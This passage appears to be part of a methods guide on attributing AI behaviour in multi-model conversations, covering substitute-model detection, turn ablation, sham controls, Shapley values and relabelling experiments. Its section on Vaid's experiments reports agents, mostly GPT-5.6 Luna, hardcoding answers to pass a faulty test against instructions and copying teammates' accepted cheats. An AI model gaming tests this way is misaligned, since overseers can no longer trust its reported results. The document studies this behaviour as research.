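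Exchangeability, the principle behind the earlier check on message lengths, limits false alarms. If the genuine model wrote the reply, each of the five answers is equally likely to score lowest. That makes $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 exactly 5 percent of the time. This holds for any history and any score. A poor score makes substitutes harder to catch but doesn't produce extra false alarms.

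The price is that four references can't settle the matter with one reply. Even a substitute that always scores lowest gets a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and only a quarter of that range lies below 0.05. In general, at false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the chance of catching a substitute from one reply is at most

$$(n+1)\alpha,$$

which is 25 percent for four references at the 5 percent level. Removing that limit would take 19 references.

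Testing several replies is the alternative. LINEUP combines $k$ ranks with Fisher's statistic,

$$F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t,$$

and raises an alarm if $F$ exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. For four replies that threshold is 15.5. A substitute that scored lowest every time would exceed it in about 96 percent of conversations.

Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. LINEUP raised a false alarm in 5.6 percent of the 160 conversations without a substitute. After four replies, it had detected the substitute in 81 percent of the 240 conversations that had one. The detection rate ranged from 57 percent when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97 percent when DeepSeek or the smaller GPT-6 Luna did. The 16 reference answers needed for one conversation cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

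An ordinary threshold did nearly as well, at 77 percent, when Tian set it using genuine conversations of the same kind from the same period. LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need a collection of such conversations. Replacing the simple rank with a comparison of the texts' numerical representations raised detection to 100 percent with 5 percent false alarms, so the shared history seems to matter more than the choice of statistic.

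References should be collected soon after the replies, and a good reason is Suzuki's finding that a model's verdicts can change overnight. There is also weak evidence from an earlier run in which Tian collected references two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag at least three about 12 percent of the time, and the run also used a different reasoning setting.

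LINEUP can check whether the model named beside a slot in a shared transcript wrote the messages in that slot. It can't show whether the history caused a behavior, because every reference answer follows the same history. Its guarantee also fails for a message that somebody picked because it was strange, so the investigator should test other replies from the same slot, chosen without reading them.

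## Removing other models' turns

A fresh rerun removes the whole shared history, while ablation can remove only the turns that other models wrote. If the tested model's refusal rate then falls from 60 to 10 percent, those turns probably contributed to the refusals. But the edit may also have removed facts the model needed or made the conversation incoherent, and either could change the rate too.

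### Ways to take out a turn

Consider a short group chat. Ana asks how to build a baking-soda volcano for a school fair, and Gemini warns that the chemicals are dangerous. Claude replies that Gemini has a point and suggests asking a teacher. Ana asks again, and Claude refuses. An investigator who suspects Gemini's warning can remove it in several ways:

| Edit | What it keeps | What can go wrong |
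|---|---|---|
| Delete the turn | Every other turn | Claude's first reply answers a message that isn't there. In other chats, two assistant turns may end up side by side, which some formats reject |
| Neutral placeholder, such as "Acknowledged" | The speaker's name and the order of turns | The history gets shorter, and Claude's first reply still mentions a missing point |
| Placeholder repeated to the original length | The length as well | The repetition looks strange |
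| One-sentence summary | The main point | The warning may survive in the summary |
| Cut everything before a point | The most recent turns | Ana's original request may disappear too |

How to edit the other model's turns depends on which influence is suspected. Replacing Gemini's turns with a summary by an uninvolved model removes most of Gemini's wording and style, so it works for testing whether Claude was imitating them. It works poorly for testing whether the warning caused the refusal, because a good summary will repeat the warning.

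Telling the model to ignore a turn is not a reliable substitute for removing it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested a system that infers what a user wants from the user's messages alone. When the system could also read the assistant's messages, its performance fell below the baseline on math and coding but stayed slightly above it on database tasks.

Asking a model to predict the result of a removal is also unreliable. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, removed agents from teams that planned tasks in Minecraft, and separately asked a model to judge how each reduced team would have done. The judgments disagreed with the actual runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the team had failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

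### What the missing turn leaves behind

Gemini's warning also survives in Claude's own first reply, which endorsed it. After removing the warning, the investigator can treat that reply in three ways:

- Keep it as recorded. The replay then measures the warning's direct effect on the refusal.
- Replace it with a placeholder too. This removes both sources of the idea, but doesn't show which one mattered.
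- Let Claude write it again without the warning. This includes any influence the warning had through Claude's own words, while Ana's messages stay fixed.

Suppose that, with Gemini's warning removed, Claude still refuses in 60 percent of replays that keep its first reply, but in only 10 percent of replays where it writes that reply again. The warning then led to refusals mainly by changing Claude's first reply. An investigator who ran only the replays that keep this reply would have wrongly concluded that Gemini's warning didn't cause the refusals. If the edited replays regenerate Claude's earlier turns, the control replays must do so too.

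Other participants' turns can also repeat or refer to what the removed model said. Grok might have written "Gemini is right about the fumes," and Ana might have said "ignore Gemini." Searching for the removed speaker's name finds these lines but misses a paraphrase of the warning that doesn't name Gemini. The investigator therefore has to read the rest of the transcript for any mention of the warning, and check any summaries and memory files in the model's history.

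### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

The largest test of neutral placeholders concerns a model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models 627 tasks of six kinds, including math, code and database queries. A simulated user revealed each task over several turns. All five models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they received the full task at once.

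Li and colleagues then replaced every assistant reply except the last in the completed conversations with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.041).

That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average, while the other four models gained. Replacing earlier replies with a placeholder can therefore remove work that the model was relying on, as well as a bad influence.

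On tasks scored as right or wrong, 50.9 percent of the failures became successes with the placeholders, and 14.7 percent of the successes became failures. These percentages exaggerate the benefit, because there were far fewer failures than successes. In total, 303 runs changed from failure to success and 195 changed from success to failure. If the placeholders had no effect, the recorded reply and the new one would be two draws from the same distribution, and changes in the two directions would be about equally common. The difference of 108 runs is too large to be due to chance, but many of the individual changes may be.

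A placeholder also shortens the history, and a shorter history might help by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short placeholders raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched ones by 0.068. Length therefore explains little of the average effect, although the interval for the difference, from −0.039 to 0.035, leaves room for a modest contribution. (The gains exceed 0.027 because this was a different, smaller set of conversations.)

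### Replacing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full task. They replaced one earlier reply, replayed the recorded user messages and let the model write its later replies again. They did this for each earlier reply, about six per conversation.

In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, 31.5 percent of the replacements in a conversation helped, 10.8 percent hurt and 57.6 percent made no difference. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect, so testing only the latest turns could miss earlier ones that affect the score.

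The 63.7 percent figure is hard to interpret without control replays. Li and colleagues compared each new score with the single recorded score, and they had selected conversations that scored badly, so some would probably have improved on a second attempt without any edit. If an unedited replay had a 10 percent chance of turning a failure into a success, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed 47 percent of the time. On the tasks scored as right or wrong, 48.4 percent of the failed conversations succeeded with at least one replacement.

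The true chance of a spontaneous recovery may be lower than 10 percent, since the models ran at temperature 0, but the results still varied between runs. When Li and colleagues repeated the most influential replacement in each of 60 conversations twice more, only 43 conversations gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. The average over all 2,973 conversations is more reliable evidence, because nobody had selected those conversations for failing.

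### Filler text that the model notices

Huang and colleagues also tested replacing earlier answers with the placeholder "[Response provided]" and added an instruction explaining what it stood for. The instruction is a second change to the context, so a careful comparison needs a control with a similar instruction. Replacing answers with one-sentence summaries preserved the quality of later answers better than placeholders did. This makes summaries useful for running a chat service, but suggests that they keep much of the influence an investigator wants to remove.

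In another experiment, Huang and colleagues examined 96 replies by GPT-5.2 in which a judge had found an error or assumption carried over from an earlier reply. They replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or code, and generated new answers. The judge found no carryover in any of them, so length alone didn't cause these errors. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over something that is no longer in its history.

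One of the new answers responded to the filler itself, apologizing that the earlier replies were "unrelated garbage text." If GPT-5.2 apologizes instead of refusing, the refusal rate falls for a reason unrelated to the removed turns. For each condition, the scorer should therefore count the replies that mention missing or strange messages.

Both studies removed the assistant's own turns, not messages from other participants. Their results support the method but provide little evidence about how strongly a model responds to other models.

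### Dropping another model's work record

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) removed text that another model had written. They used 500 software-repair tasks and two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one. One model began the repair and the other took over partway through. The second model received either the full record of the first model's reasoning, commands and results, or only the task, the edited files and a short notice that a previous agent had worked on them.

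They measured how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered. If $R$ is the share of tasks solved after the handoff, and $R_{\text{weak}}$ and $R_{\text{strong}}$ are the shares each model solves alone, then

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{R-R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}}}.$$

| Handoff | Full record | Record dropped, files kept | Change in tasks solved |
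|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol | 36% | 84% | +12.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% | +3.1 points |
| Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% | −5.6 points |
| Opus to Haiku | 50% | 28% | −4.7 points |

All four changes were statistically significant. The weaker models' records hurt the stronger models' performance, while the stronger models' records helped the weaker ones. Someone who saw Sol fail after taking over from Luna could therefore easily underestimate Sol. Describing "other models' messages" as a single influence would also be misleading, because removing them can help or hurt depending on which model wrote them.

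Dropping the record did not remove all of the predecessor's influence. Sol solved 83.7 percent of the tasks when it worked alone and 79.7 percent of the same tasks when it inherited Luna's files without the record. For Opus, the figures were 79.2 and 72.4 percent. The weaker models' edits to the files probably explain part of these gaps.

The notice about a previous agent may also have mattered. For the handoff from Haiku to Opus, Ganz and colleagues tested a similar notice with the full record kept. Opus solved 69.3 percent of tasks with the record alone, 70.5 percent with the record and the notice, and 72.1 percent with the record dropped. The notice might therefore account for a good part of Claude's small gain. They report no such control for GPT, which gained much more from dropping the record.

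These handoffs differ from a group chat because the new model received its predecessor's turns as though they were its own, and because dropping the record removed command output along with the other model's words. The experiment shows that an inherited record can change performance substantially, but it doesn't show whether the record's opinions, style or facts caused the change.

### Removing the other side of a debate

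Debates allow other models' turns to be removed more cleanly. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers over several rounds. In the debate condition, each copy received its own previous answer and those of the other two. In the control condition, it received the same message without the others' answers, for the same number of rounds, so the model had equal opportunity to reconsider in both conditions.

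Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36 percent in the control. The difference measures the total effect of communication. All the participants were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how different models would influence one another.

Batra and colleagues also removed parts of a message in cases where another copy disagreed with the tested one. They gave the tested copy the other copy's full message, only the final answer, only the reasoning, or neither, and measured how far each version shifted the log-odds toward the other copy's answer and away from the tested copy's previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone shifted the log-odds by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and 3.7. Reasoning often makes the answer obvious even without the final line,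 so the 1.31 probably includes some of the answer's influence.

For Qwen, the two parts added up to the effect of the full message. For Gemma, their sum was 0.43 too high, which suggests that they partly duplicated each other. For Llama it was 0.69 too low, so the answer and the reasoning had more influence together. Write $\Delta_a$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_f$ for the effects of the answer, the reasoning and the full message. Removing the answer from the full message then has the effect

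$$\Delta_f-\Delta_r=\Delta_a-(\Delta_a+\Delta_r-\Delta_f).$$

The answer therefore looks 0.43 less important for Gemma, and 0.69 more important for Llama, when the investigator removes it from the full message than when they add it to an empty one. Investigators who report an ablation should say whether they measured the effect of removing or adding the text.

With open models, the investigator can also leave the message in the history but block the model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. In Qwen, blocking reduced the message's effect 80 percent as much as replacing the message with filler did. The figure was 132 percent in Llama and 117 percent in Gemma. Qwen has additional layers that carry information forward without ordinary attention, so some of the message still got through. The figures above 100 percent show that blocking a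 message is not equivalent to replacing it with filler.

### When the removal breaks the conversation

Models tend to repeat their recent behavior, but this tendency may depend on the conversation staying coherent. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested this with three kinds of behavior: refusing, giving false answers and agreeing too readily with the user. They built conversations from lists of questions, either arranged so that neighboring questions were similar or shuffled at random. For each behavior, they added two probabilities:

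$$C=P(\text{present}\mid\text{present before})+P(\text{absent}\mid\text{absent before}).$$

If the previous turn carries no information about the next one, $C=1$. Across three open models and six sets of questions, $C$ averaged 1.31 in the coherent conversations and 1.06 in the shuffled ones. Refusal changed most. On one set of questions, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent after an answer. With the questions shuffled, they refused 75 percent of the time after a refusal and 66 percent after an answer.

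Some of this difference comes from the questions. Two similar harmful requests in a row will often both draw refusals even if the first is not in the model's context. Simhi and colleagues controlled for this in a Llama model by comparing its answers to the same questions after different previous behavior. For refusal, $C$ was then 1.17 on one set of questions and 1.05 on the other, compared with three-model averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. Carryover is therefore probably weaker than the main results suggest.

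The experiment shuffled topics and didn't delete turns, so we can only infer that its result applies to ablation. Suppose Claude refuses because it has already refused twice, and Gemini's messages have no effect. If deleting those messages makes the conversation disjointed and so weakens the influence of Claude's earlier refusals, the refusal rate will fall. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that Gemini's messages had caused Claude to refuse.

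A sham removal can detect this mistake. The investigator removes other turns of similar number, length and position that don't contain the suspected influence, and makes the same kind of edit. Here are invented rates for such a test:

| History | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 60% |
| Unrelated turns removed | 40% |
| Gemini's warnings removed | 10% |

The relevant difference is the 30-point gap between the two removals, not the 50-point gap between the unedited history and the one without the warnings. If both removals gave 10 percent, the edit itself could explain the whole change. The sham turns need to be chosen carefully, since a turn that seems unrelated may still affect the result.

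The turns just before the tested reply need the most care. When Simhi and colleagues alternated between two topics, the pattern they had found in coherent conversations disappeared. It returned when the previous question was on the same topic, even if the one before that was not. If a placeholder would leave an obvious gap, a resampled turn without the suspected feature is a safer replacement.

### When either of two turns is enough

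Removing one turn at a time also fails when the transcript contains the same influence twice. If Gemini and Grok both warn Ana about dangerous chemicals, and either warning is enough to make Claude refuse, Claude will still refuse when an investigator removes either one alone. The investigator might conclude that neither warning mattered, although removing both would have prevented the refusal. This error is easy to make in shared transcripts because models often repeat one another.

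*MeClear* (2026), which concerns harmful entries in an agent's memory, proves the general case. Suppose any one of $r$ turns is enough to raise the rate of a behavior by $\Delta$, and having several of them raises it no further. If $r\ge2$, removing just one of these turns doesn't change the rate at all, because at least one other remains.

The simplest remedy is group removal, which means removing every turn that contains the suspected idea, including any in which the tested model repeated it. Grouping turns by idea is safer here than grouping them by author, since removing everything Gemini wrote would leave Grok's warning in place. Group removal can still miss an effect if one turn in the group encourages the behavior and another discourages it, because the two can cancel. A larger removal also disrupts the conversation more, so its sham control must be equally large.

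The investigator can also start from the history without any of the warnings and restore only Gemini's, then only Grok's. If either warning brings the refusals back by itself, it is sufficient to cause them. If neither does but both together do, the refusals required both warnings.

Shapley values, which can divide credit among resampled steps, can also combine all these comparisons into one number per turn. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ turns under study and $v(S)$ the rate of the behavior when only the turns in $S$ remain and placeholders replace the rest. The value of turn $i$ is

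$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of turn $i$ is the change from restoring that turn, averaged over every possible order of restoring the turns. If any one of $r$ redundant turns is enough to raise the rate by $\Delta$, the first one restored raises it by $\Delta$ and the others add nothing. Each has a $1/r$ chance of being first, so each receives $\Delta/r$. *SAVOIR* (2026) applies the method to individual remarks in a dialogue and lists the properties that make it attractive: the values add up to the total effect, interchangeable turns receive equal values, and a turn that never changes anything receives zero.

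*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with overlapping agents. Two roles received 3 and 11 points of credit in an estimate that considered many combinations of agents, but 0 and 8 when agents were removed one at a time.

Sampling makes these guarantees only approximate. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some can fail if the model's output changes between repeated calls. Two identical warnings may receive different estimates by chance, and the estimates may not add up to the total if the investigator measures the same history several times and gets different rates. Measuring each history once and reusing the result makes the estimates add up again, but it doesn't remove the sampling error.

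The main drawback is the number of histories to test. With 100 continuations of each history, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Histories for $n$ turns | Runs for 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole group | $2$ | 200 |
| Remove each turn alone | $n+1$ | 1,100 |
| Also restore each turn alone | $2n+2$ | 2,200 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 102,400 |

Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs. Fifty orders of ten turns require at most 452 histories, or 45,200 runs at 100 continuations each. Treating turns with the same idea as one unit reduces the number much further. Three such groups have eight combinations, which require 800 runs. Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that Lu and colleagues describe, can then divide each group's share among its members.

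Methods that need less computation are often good enough. Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time identified the most important agents as well as methods that tested many combinations, with between a twelfth and half of the computation. However, their agents had specialized roles, so one could seldom do another's work. Removing one model at a time would work poorly in a group chat where five models have repeated the same warning, because the other four warnings would remain. It is sensible to remove the whole group first, and to compute Shapley values only if the group has an effect and the division of credit matters.

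Even exact Shapley values don't account for how the repetitions arose. If Gemini's warning prompted nine other models to repeat it, each of the ten messages gets a tenth of the credit for the effect on Claude, even though the other nine might not have existed without Gemini's. Measuring Gemini's full contribution, its total effect, requires branching the conversation from a point before the first warning.

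## Keeping the words and changing the apparent author, style or label

If Claude stops refusing once an investigator removes Gemini's warning about the baking-soda volcano, the warning probably contributed to the refusals. But removing it also removed a claim about dangerous chemicals, an alarmed tone and the fact that another participant had objected. Any of these could have led Claude to refuse, and the drop in refusals doesn't show which one did. To tell them apart, the investigator keeps the warning and changes one feature of it.

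| Suspected feature | Edit to Gemini's warning |
|---|---|
| What it says | Replace it with an irrelevant remark, still under Gemini's name |
| Who seems to have written it | Put Grok's or Ana's name on the same words |
| Its role | Present the same words as a tool result, or as Claude's own earlier turn |
| Whether anyone approved it | Add or remove a line in which a moderator endorses it |
| How it is phrased | State the same facts calmly |
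| How often it appears | Include it once, twice or three times |

### A partner's words and the fact that a partner spoke

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of its presence. Pairs of small open models played ten-round games in which each player chose A or B every round. In half the games, both players also sent a one-sentence message before choosing. Players changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them.

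The researchers then replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages. They kept the earlier history fixed, gave the model seven versions of the latest message and recorded its probability of choosing A. If that probability is $p_t$ in one round and $p_{t+1}$ in the next, two independent draws differ with probability

$$E_t=p_t(1-p_{t+1})+(1-p_t)\,p_{t+1}.$$

The table shows by how many percentage points each version reduced this expected switching rate, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

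| Latest text in the history | Qwen | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, shown as the partner's | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the model's own | 4.4 | −2.1 |
| Model's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated sentences, introduced as unrelated text | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated sentences, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −10.9 |
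| No message | 0 | 0 |

Granite's results show that an ablation can hide a message's effect. Deleting the partner's message made almost no difference, but replacing it with remarks such as "The sky is blue" made expected switching 10 points higher than with the real message. The presence of a message apparently made Granite's choices less steady, and the content of the real message offset that.

In Qwen, the effect of the partner's name depended on the words attributed to the partner. Attributing the real message to the partner rather than to Qwen itself reduced switching by a further 8.6 points, while attributing the unrelated sentences to the partner increased it by 15.6 points. The second comparison changed more than the name, though, because the version without the partner's name introduced the sentences as "Extra unrelated text," which amounts to a hint to ignore them.

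The effect of a message can also depend on what happened just before it. In a companion experiment, Lorè and colleagues gave Gemma either a selfish message or a cooperative one. The selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points when the partner had just chosen A, and lowered it by 24.3 points when the partner had just chosen B.

These are all direct effects on the next decision. Over complete games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, so most of that reduction probably came through earlier messages and the steadier play that followed them. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

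### The same claim in a different role

In a group chat, Claude receives its own mistakes as assistant text and Gemini's as user text. If Claude corrects Gemini's mistakes more often than its own, the reason could be the role label rather than the mistakes themselves. Presenting identical text under a different source tests this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this edit a "provenance swap".

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran such a test on nine models:

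1. Let the model start on a math or logic problem, and insert a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into its reasoning.
2. Let it continue for two turns, and keep only the problems on which it fails to correct the claim.
3. Add a second copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block. The baseline has no second copy.
4. Ask the model to audit its reasoning, with the same wording every time, and count how often it explicitly rejects the claim.

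The study covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one outside role significantly raised the correction rate, and the most effective role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never rejected the wrong claim in logic problems at baseline, but rejected it 93 percent of the time when a copy of it appeared as a user message.

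The second copy could have helped just by drawing attention to the error. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on math problems, where the baseline rate was 17 percent. Putting the second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23 percent, while putting it in a memory block raised the rate to 70 percent.

Further variations suggest that the role was only part of the explanation. A copy in plain brackets, with no role of its own, gave 33 percent. A copy in a system message, the same role as the memory block, gave 30 percent when a nonsense word replaced "memory". In this model, the word "memory" seems to have mattered more than the role, which the paper's title emphasizes.

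The effect of relabeling also depends on which outcome is measured. At baseline, Qwen gave the right final answer to 77 percent of the math problems and Llama to 70 percent, although they had hardly ever rejected the wrong claim. Relabeling did not significantly change those figures, so its main effect was on whether the models mentioned the error. Relabeling may also have less effect on reasoning models, since DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in all 57 of its trials, whatever the role.

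### Crossing the real author with the apparent one

When the real author might matter too, the investigator can test every combination of real and apparent author. Chae and colleagues did this with the models that rated sets of story ingredients. Each model rated sets it had selected and sets another model had selected, and both kinds appeared under the label "your own selection" and under the label "another language model". Scores were higher under "your own selection", whoever had made the selection. No model's reputation can explain this difference, because the labels named no model.

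The lack of an effect from the real author is less informative, because Chae and colleagues deliberately paired selections that the judge scored about equally without labels, which removed most of any difference. The unlabeled scores also provided a baseline, which showed that the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. Without it, comparing the two labels would have shown only the gap between their scores.

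A simpler edit is to remove names altogether. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compares debates among copies of a small Llama model with and without cues about who had written what. In some examples with the cues, an agent reached the right conclusion but then deferred to a peer. These examples were selected, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### One cheat under many labels

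Vaid applied one-feature edits on a much larger scale, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a single model session, counted once per round. About 80 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the expected answer for that one input. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. A program flagged likely cheats, and in most experiments language models then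 checked the flagged cases without knowing which condition they came from.

In teams whose live members wrote the record, the cheating rates were 94 percent after an accepted cheat and 4 percent after only honest work. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing the cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead the next to cheat too. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. The later rate of 4 percent may be so low partly because the teams without a cheat tended to have problems where cheating was less likely.

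Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by controlling what the record contained. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44 percent of Luna agents cheated. With one, 96 percent did, and with three, all of them did. The increase from one accepted cheat is still very large, but it is 52 points rather than 90. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 percent with one accepted cheat and to 94 percent with three, so the first had a far larger effect than the next two.

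The next table shows what happened to Luna's cheating rate when Vaid changed one feature of a history that contained a cheat.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Show the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, not a teammate's | 100% | 86% |
| Remove the accepted and rejected labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 96% | 81% |
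| Add a line stating that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Add a note that the test is known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add a chat message from the cheater endorsing the cheat (no labels) | 64% | 63% |
| Add a chat message from an honest agent warning against it (no labels) | 64% | 21% |

Approval clearly increased copying. In Vaid's pooled comparisons, the odds of copying were 22 times higher for an accepted cheat than for the same cheat with a rejection, a reversed acceptance or no label. But odds ratios look large when rates are close to 100 percent. The fall from 96 to 68 percent after the audit line is an elevenfold change in odds, yet most agents still copied the cheat. The audit line also included a penalty for the cheater, so it changed more than the approval.

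Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, or they may copy it because it gives them working code for a test they can't pass honestly. The label edits support the first explanation, and the fact that many agents copied a rejected cheat supports the second. Both are probably partly true.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The experiment had no matching group that saw no cheat, so it is hard to say how much of that was copying. Luna's cheating rate when the record showed no cheat ranged from zero to 44 percent across the experiments.

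Changing the apparent author had a smaller effect. All 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but most of the copying didn't depend on the apparent author. Chen and colleagues found a difference in the other direction, with Qwen adopting a wrong claim 83 percent of the time when it came from its own reasoning and at most 3 percent when it came from an outside source. Whether a model gives more weight to its own text or to someone else's evidently depends on the task.

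The code itself affected the agents more than the author's name attached to it. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Text from a real run is therefore the safer choice, just as resampled sentences are safer than handwritten ones.

### What the history carried, and what the model contributed

Vaid also tested whether the habit lasted. Agents first worked on a problem with a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty, and then received a new problem with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70 percent of the agents who had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

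The model was the same in all these conditions, so the full conversation must have caused most of the effect. It contained the teammate's cheat and usually the agent's own, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The notes may have passed on a little of the habit, but with 168 agents in each group, a rough 95 percent interval for the 7-point difference runs from −3 to 17 points.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs, so it wasn't honest merely because it failed to notice the chance to cheat. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its cheating rate after that history is about 3.5 percent.

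Luna's behavior depended heavily on whether the record contained an accepted cheat, so its cheating was not a fixed habit of the model. Claude's behavior didn't measurably change after the same kind of record, so not every model would have cheated there.

That doesn't show that Claude models in general resist such influence. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid notes that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results could also vary widely between problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30 percent of agents on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

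### Checking the text the model received

An edit can fail without any visible sign. Chen and colleagues used a digital fingerprint to confirm that every copy of the wrong claim was identical. But Gemma 3's format has no role for tool results, so the software dropped the message containing the claim before it reached the model. The correction rate stayed at exactly the baseline of 30 percent, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the tool role had no effect. The same format turned the memory entry into an ordinary user message. Investigators should therefore compare the complete text that reaches the model in the two conditions and confirm that it differs only where intended.

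Other turns may contradict a new label. If the investigator puts Grok's name on Gemini's warning, a later "Gemini is right" no longer makes sense. Changing that line too keeps the conversation coherent, but it is a second edit, so the control needs an equally small change in the same place.

### Checking a paraphrase

Changing the wording is harder to control than changing a label, because any rewording may affect the reply. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When the researchers only paraphrased a sentence in each question, 14.1 percent of the answers changed, so the first figure alone could overstate the effect of gender.

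They recommend comparing a targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The sizes must match because larger paraphrases changed more answers. On one question about patient care, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of altered tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent. Sampling repeated answers to the unedited text is not a substitute for this comparison. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between samples, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

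For a behavior such as refusal, the investigator can write $k$ harmless paraphrases of the turn and compare the average refusal rate after them with the rate after the targeted edit:

$$p(m,h_{\text{edit}})-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p(m,h_{\text{para},j}).$$

Comparing rates like this is better than counting changed answers, because two edits can change equally many answers even though one pushes them all toward refusal and the other pushes them in both directions. Yang and colleagues found an effect that barely showed in the count of changed answers. When they changed the gender in short biographies from male to female, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about half a unit, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase.

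A null result needs a check that the test can detect an effect. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, an edit that should change the answer. The answer changed in 87 percent of cases for the smaller of two Llama models. For the volcano chat, the investigator could replace Gemini's warning with a rule against chemistry questions. If even that doesn't raise the refusal rate, the test is too weak to show that tone has no effect.

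### Rewriting twice

Suppose the investigator asks a language model to make Gemini's warning calmer. The rewriter may also correct typos, shorten sentences or drop a fact, as happened in some of Tian's style rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. If $C(x)$ is a calm rewrite of the warning $x$, and $A(C(x))$ is an alarmed rewrite of that, the effect of the alarmed tone is

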